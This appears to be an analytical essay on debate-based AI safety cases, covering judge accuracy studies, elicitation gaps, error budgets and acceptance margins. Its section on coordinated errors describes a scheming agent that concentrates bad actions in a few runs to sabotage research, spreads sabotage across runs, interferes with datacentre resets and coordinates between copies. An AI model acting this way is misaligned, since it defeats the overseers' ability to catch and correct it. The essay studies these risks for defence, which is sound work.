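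Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. When the researchers later added olympiad-style maths, the gpt-oss pairing gained about 6 points over consultancy, although it had gained almost nothing on programming. But its judge did equally well when it saw the solution without any arguments, so the critic may only have undone the harm from the proposer's one-sided case.

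Researchers need labels to measure the critic's advantage, so they can't measure it on tasks without answers. They can still read the judge's verdicts to see whether it checks objections, but if the dispute is about how to interpret an experiment, the judge may have nothing to calculate. Elasky and colleagues hope critics could expose hidden assumptions in research proposals, but they say their experiments don't test this.

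### Human judges and AI judges

The October 2026 study of human and AI judges used questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each in three turns of at most 100 words. The judges chose an answer before and after reading the debate. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

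The study collected 507 human decisions across five experiments. In the basic debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. In consultancy, where one model argued for an assigned answer, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Combining several people's votes after a debate, with more weight on confident votes, gave an accuracy of 65.3%.

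Results for AI judges were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% accuracy before the debate to 90.4% after it. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance, and the small open-weight model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%.

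I would be careful about concluding from this that humans make better judges. After the debate, humans were still less accurate than GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4, which probably already knew many of the facts and had less room to improve. The human experiments averaged about 100 decisions each, so the 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points and could be no better than guessing. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no domain experts verified them.

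Both this study and the one by Elasky and colleagues tested finished models without training them to debate. They measure the quality of the judge's verdicts before debaters can learn the judge's weaknesses. The two maths training experiments showed that the verdicts can get worse during training, and that the proposer can sometimes keep improving anyway. A 14-point improvement in a judge's labels therefore doesn't imply any particular reduction in the elicitation gap.

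### From maths to open research questions

A small gap in maths with an AI judge may understate the gap on open research questions, because DeepMind's judge could solve about two thirds of the maths problems itself. For example, a judge might accept 90% of correct maths solutions and 40% of wrong ones, but 70% of correct research claims and 60% of wrong ones. Distinguishing right from wrong with the same confidence would then take more than 30 times as many verdicts on research claims. The proposer would probably learn less from the same amount of training on those claims.

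Some research skills may also be hard to defend in a debate. Buhl and colleagues worry that people and models learn some truths only from many examples, and they mention research taste, the sense of which projects are worth pursuing. Debate training might not bring out this skill, as with the agent that could predict failed experiments but couldn't explain why.

Debate may also struggle with conclusions that depend on many uncertain results. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a model is safe but share one unproven assumption. A debate about any single paper might reveal no error, even though confidence in the overall conclusion is far too high. They think existing debate protocols have no good way to combine such evidence. Maths problems with one final answer don't test whether a protocol can do this.

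The measured gap could be small on research questions just because RLVR is unavailable and methods that need no labels track something other than the truth. In that case, a small gap wouldn't rule out hidden ability.

Replacing the AI judge with a human could narrow the gap if people reward good arguments that the AI judge ignores, or widen it if debaters learn to exploit a bias that people share. The simulated human judge in the safety case sketch could also introduce its own errors.

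Buhl and colleagues propose testing human judgement in areas like maths, where researchers can compare it with the truth, but acknowledge that the results may not generalise to areas where they can't. In those areas, researchers could check whether people's verdicts look reasonable and avoid known biases, but unidentified biases could still affect both the verdicts and the check.

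## How large a gap is tolerable?

No one appears to have published a figure for the largest elicitation gap that a debate-based safety case can tolerate. Buhl and colleagues don't give one, and they also leave open how much systematic error in human judgement is acceptable. A company would have to work out its own limit, starting from the number of wrong answers it can accept.

### The error budget

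The safety case ends with the claim that the agent can't cause unacceptable harm at its error rate. Checking that claim requires three numbers: the error rate ε, the number of actions n the agent takes before staff reset the datacentre, and the smallest number of bad actions Z that would sabotage the research. Buhl and colleagues don't assign values to any of them.

Suppose that the agent takes 200 actions per run, that sabotage takes 10 bad ones, and that each action goes wrong independently with probability ε. The chance of sabotage in one run is then

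P(at least Z bad actions) = Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = Z to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i actions out of n.

| Error rate | Chance of 10 or more bad actions in one run |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% (about 1 in 25,000) |
| 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0.7% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 5% | More than 50% |

Going from 1% to 3% multiplies the chance by about 2,000. If a 2-point gap means 2 more wrong actions per hundred, it could use up the whole budget.

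These figures are for a single run. Each run of the agent in the sketch lasts about 12 hours, so it could complete about 700 runs a year. The chance that at least one of those runs contains ten bad actions is about 3% at an error rate of 1%, and about 50% at an error rate of 1.5%.

Z can also fall over time. Buhl and colleagues point out that training continues during deployment, which could make the agent more capable and let it do the same damage with fewer bad actions. If five bad actions are enough, the chance per run at a 1% error rate rises from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 20. If one bad action is enough, the chance rises to 87%, and the company would need an error rate of about 1 in 200,000 to keep the chance per run at 1 in 1,000.

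Buhl and colleagues don't claim that the sketch works when a single mistake can be disastrous. For such cases, they suggest holding debates about many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, though they don't expect this to be enough by itself.

### Coordinated errors

The table assumes that errors are independent, which is risky. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about an agent that deliberately misbehaves only where the judge can't tell, so they treat every remaining error as if a skilled adversary had chosen it.

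Such an agent has no reason to spread its errors evenly. At a 1% error rate it takes two bad actions per run on average, but it could behave perfectly in four runs out of five and take ten bad actions in the fifth. The average is unchanged, yet 20% of runs now contain enough bad actions for sabotage. No other pattern gives a higher share, because Markov's inequality guarantees that

P(at least Z bad actions) ≤ nε / Z,

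which is 200 × 0.01 / 10 = 0.2 here. That is about 5,000 times the chance with independent errors. To keep the chance at 1 in 1,000 however the agent arranges its errors, the company would need an error rate of 0.005%, or one bad action in 20,000. With independent errors, 1.5% was enough.

The agent might also spread one act of sabotage over several runs. Staff reset the datacentre to prevent this, but the agent could interfere with the reset. Separate copies might also arrive at the same plan without communicating, since they are the same model. Five runs with two bad actions each would then add up to the ten bad actions.

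The sketch includes one more safeguard: the company trains a "checker" version of the model by debate, has it debate the finished research paper several times, and uses the paper only if it passes every time. Suppose a false paper has a 30% chance of passing one debate. If the debates are independent, its chance of passing five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But if the same misleading argument either succeeds in all five debates or fails in all five, the chance is still 30%.

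Buhl and colleagues also mention a version of the argument that adds up losses instead of counting bad actions. Compared with an aligned system, the total loss would be at most on the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T.

Here ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause, k is the delay before retraining, T is the total number of decisions, and ε′ is the error rate at equilibrium. The first term is the loss from mistakes the agent makes before retraining corrects them. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its contribution to the average loss per decision shrinks. The second term is the loss from errors that the debates never correct, and grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

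For example, let ρ be 1, k be 100 decisions and ε′ be 1%. After 100 million decisions, both terms equal one million (ignoring constant factors), and after that the second is larger. If a gap raises ε′ to 3%, the second term triples, and more frequent retraining doesn't reduce it.

The bound covers coordinated errors only if ρ is large enough. If nine bad actions have no effect and the tenth ruins the research, the tenth decision accounts for all the harm, so ρ must be at least as large as that harm. The bound may then be too loose to be reassuring.

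### From the gap to the error rate

The budget is stated as an error rate, and an elicitation gap doesn't translate directly into one because the number of extra errors it causes depends on the critic and the judge. A toy model with made-up numbers illustrates this.

Let h be the probability that a correct answer wins its debate, and d the probability that the critic defeats a flawed one. A correct answer then earns the proposer h on average, and a flawed answer earns 1 − d. Correctness pays only if h is larger than 1 − d, or equivalently

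d > 1 − h.

If correct answers win 70% of the time, the critic must defeat more than 30% of flawed answers:

| Flawed answers the critic defeats | Reward for a correct answer | Reward for a flawed answer | Advantage of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 35% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 |

Whether an elicitation gap is tolerable depends on how well the critic performs as well as on the size of the gap. Suppose one critic defeats 60% of flawed answers and could defeat 70% if it used everything it knew. Its gap is 10 points, but training still clearly favours correct answers. Suppose another critic defeats 25% and could defeat 35%. Its gap is also 10 points, but training favours flawed answers, and closing the gap would make it favour correct ones.

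The same model converts foregone reward into errors. Each time the proposer gives a flawed answer where it could have given a correct one, it loses h + d − 1 in expected reward. If its foregone reward is at most α and correctness pays, then

share of avoidable wrong answers ≤ α / (h + d − 1).

With α = 0.01, the share is at most 3.3% against the critic that defeats 60% of flawed answers, but it could be 20% against the one that defeats 35%. A company that knows only α, or only the proposer's accuracy gap, can't tell which case it is in.

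A high d does not help if h is low. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic won nearly every debate, so d was close to 1, h was close to 0, and the proposer got almost no reward for being correct. A critic that improves by bluffing can therefore reduce the gap a company can tolerate.

Elasky and colleagues measured something close to these quantities in finished models. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge accepted wrong answers at a rate 7.3 to 10 points lower than when only the proposer argued, and rejected correct answers at roughly the same rate. In the toy model, this would raise d by 0.07 to 0.10 and leave h roughly unchanged. An advantage of 0.05 would more than double, while an advantage of 0.30 would grow by a third at most. In the other two pairings the critic made no clear difference, so a company with a judge like those could not tolerate a larger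 gap than it could without the critic.

Elasky and colleagues consider false acceptances worse than false rejections, because false acceptances teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. In the toy model, both errors reduce the advantage of being correct by the same amount. A judge that rejects many correct answers therefore leaves less room for a weak critic, even if it rarely accepts a wrong one.

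### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved how close to equilibrium the debaters must be. The required closeness depends on how sensitive the proposer's argument is to mistakes in its subclaims.

An argument is stable if small errors in its subclaims cause only small errors in its conclusion. Let S be the largest factor by which errors can grow in one step. For example, suppose two thirds of studies find a drug effective, and the argument concludes that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that conclusion. A 25% chance of error in each favourable study can therefore make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so S is 4.

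If the argument branches into subclaims R times, an honest proposer can count on an average reward of at least 1/S^(R+1) on questions that meet the assumptions. The theorem then says that if neither debater's foregone reward reaches

ε / S^(R+1),

the proposer gives wrong answers to fewer than 5ε of the questions. This holds at every approximate equilibrium of that quality, so it doesn't matter which one training finds.

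The condition is very strict. With S = 4 and R = 3, S^(R+1) is 256. To guarantee an error rate below 5%, we set ε to 1%, and each debater's forgone reward must be under 0.01/256, or about 0.00004 per debate. If the standard deviation of rewards is about 0.5, researchers would need about 160 million debates to measure an average reward with a standard error that small. Measuring the elicitation gap to the nearest percentage point can't confirm that the condition holds.

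The theorem's other assumptions must also hold on nearly every question. In this example, the proposer must be able to answer its own subclaims on all but about one question in 25,000, and its arguments must be stable on all but the same fraction. Debaters that miss these targets may still answer well, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

Even when every condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over a given set of questions. The remaining wrong answers might all concern one topic or occur in one run. The theorem could therefore supply the error rate for the budget, but it would not justify assuming that errors are independent.

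### When users get more out of the model

An error rate measured in debate training applies to the model's behavior during that training. Users may later add tools, better prompts or further fine-tuning. A new scaffold might raise the model's accuracy but also let it produce flawed answers of a kind absent from the critic's training.

A scaffold can use up the slack without any change to the model's weights. If it makes the proposer's flawed answers harder to attack, d might fall from 60% to 35%, which would cut the advantage of being correct from 0.30 to 0.05. A more capable agent may also need fewer bad actions to do serious harm, which shrinks the error budget.

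Continuing debates during deployment helps only if they cover the system people use and the critic gets the same tools as the proposer. Buhl and colleagues want a separate argument for the copy that advises staff, partly because the company may fine-tune it differently after debate training. Neither argument would cover another copy that a team adapts for a new job without any debates.

For this purpose, the company should measure the gap from the debate-trained weights, using every method that users could plausibly apply later, and repeat the measurement when better methods appear.

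### When debate costs too much

A gap small enough for safety may still be too large for a developer with competitors. If debate training reduces capability too much, developers may choose another method, and the safety case would not apply to the models they train with it.

How much capability a developer loses by using debate depends on the alternative. RLVR beat debate on DeepMind's maths problems, but it isn't available for open research questions. The likely alternative there is a judge without a critic, which did worse than debate on the same maths problems. If that result holds for research questions, debate would be the more capable option on the tasks it is meant for. A competitor might instead train with RLVR on maths and code and rely on those skills carrying over to research. No published experiment appears to have compared that approach with debate.

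Debate also takes more compute to train, though running debates afterwards may take less. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judge's performance did not measurably change, so a single critique might be enough for the debates that continue in deployment. They didn't test whether rebuttals matter during training.

Prover-estimator debate has a different drawback. If the only argument the proposer can find is unstable, the proposer loses on average even when its answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The company would therefore miss some correct answers that both debaters know.

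A reader commenting on the online version of the safety case sketch asked how competitive the team wanted debate to be, and whether a "competitiveness case" would follow. A co-author replied at length but didn't name a target. He had already conceded that debate wouldn't be competitive if people needed advice on questions far from those they judge reliably and the debaters couldn't bridge the distance.

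He later compared the situation to physics. An AI might know a better theory that debate can't convey to people, who would have to keep using the old theory within its known limits. This would restrict what they could do with the AI. He thought that would be acceptable unless success depended on the better theory, for instance because it gave a rival AI a decisive edge. He saw a reasonable chance of avoiding that situation. The reader doubted that people could identify the limits of their theories well enough, especially in philosophy.

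That exchange doesn't give a number either, but it suggests how to look for one. A developer could ask how much worse its model can be at a particular job before a competitor's advantage matters. The answer might be several points for an internal research assistant and close to zero for a system that has to defend a network against other AI systems.

### An acceptance rule

Once a company has chosen the largest gap it can accept, called the margin, it has to allow for uncertainty in the measured gap. A safe rule is to accept the model only if the upper confidence limit of the gap is below the margin. If the measured gap is 2.6 ± 2 points, the upper limit is 4.6, so the model passes with a margin of 5 points but fails with a margin of 4. Drug trials use the same kind of rule to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an established one.

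Accepting the model just because the gap isn't significantly different from zero would be a mistake. A smaller test might give a gap of 2.6 ± 3.8 points. That interval includes zero, but its upper limit is 6.4, so the model fails with either margin. Under the upper-limit rule, a company can't pass by running a test too small to detect a problem.

The error budget and the toy model together show where a margin of 4 or 5 points could come from. Suppose the company can accept bad actions at a rate of 1.5%, and debaters at full strength would still let through 1%. That leaves 0.5 points for errors caused by the gap. Treat each action as the answer to one question, and assume that the company discards every answer that the critic defeats. A gap of G points then lets through G × (1 − d) points of extra errors, so

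margin = 0.5 / (1 − d).

The model passes if the critic defeats 90% of flawed answers, which gives a margin of 5 points, but fails if the critic defeats 87.5%, which gives a margin of 4. With the critic that defeats 60%, the margin is only 1.25 points. Since d is also a measurement, the company should use the lower confidence limit for d. If the errors could be coordinated, a 1.5% error rate would already be far too high, leaving no margin.

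The company should set the margin before it measures the gap, or it will be tempted to choose a margin of 5 points after seeing a result of 4.6. DeepMind's gap of 2.6 points would fail a margin of 5, because its upper limit is about 5.6 after the rough correction for repeated attempts.

Confidence limits also don't cover abilities that every elicitation method missed. Tests on password-locked models can give a rough estimate of how much the methods miss. If the methods typically miss one point, the company should subtract it from the margin. A margin of 5 then becomes 4, and a gap of 2.6 ± 2 fails it as well.
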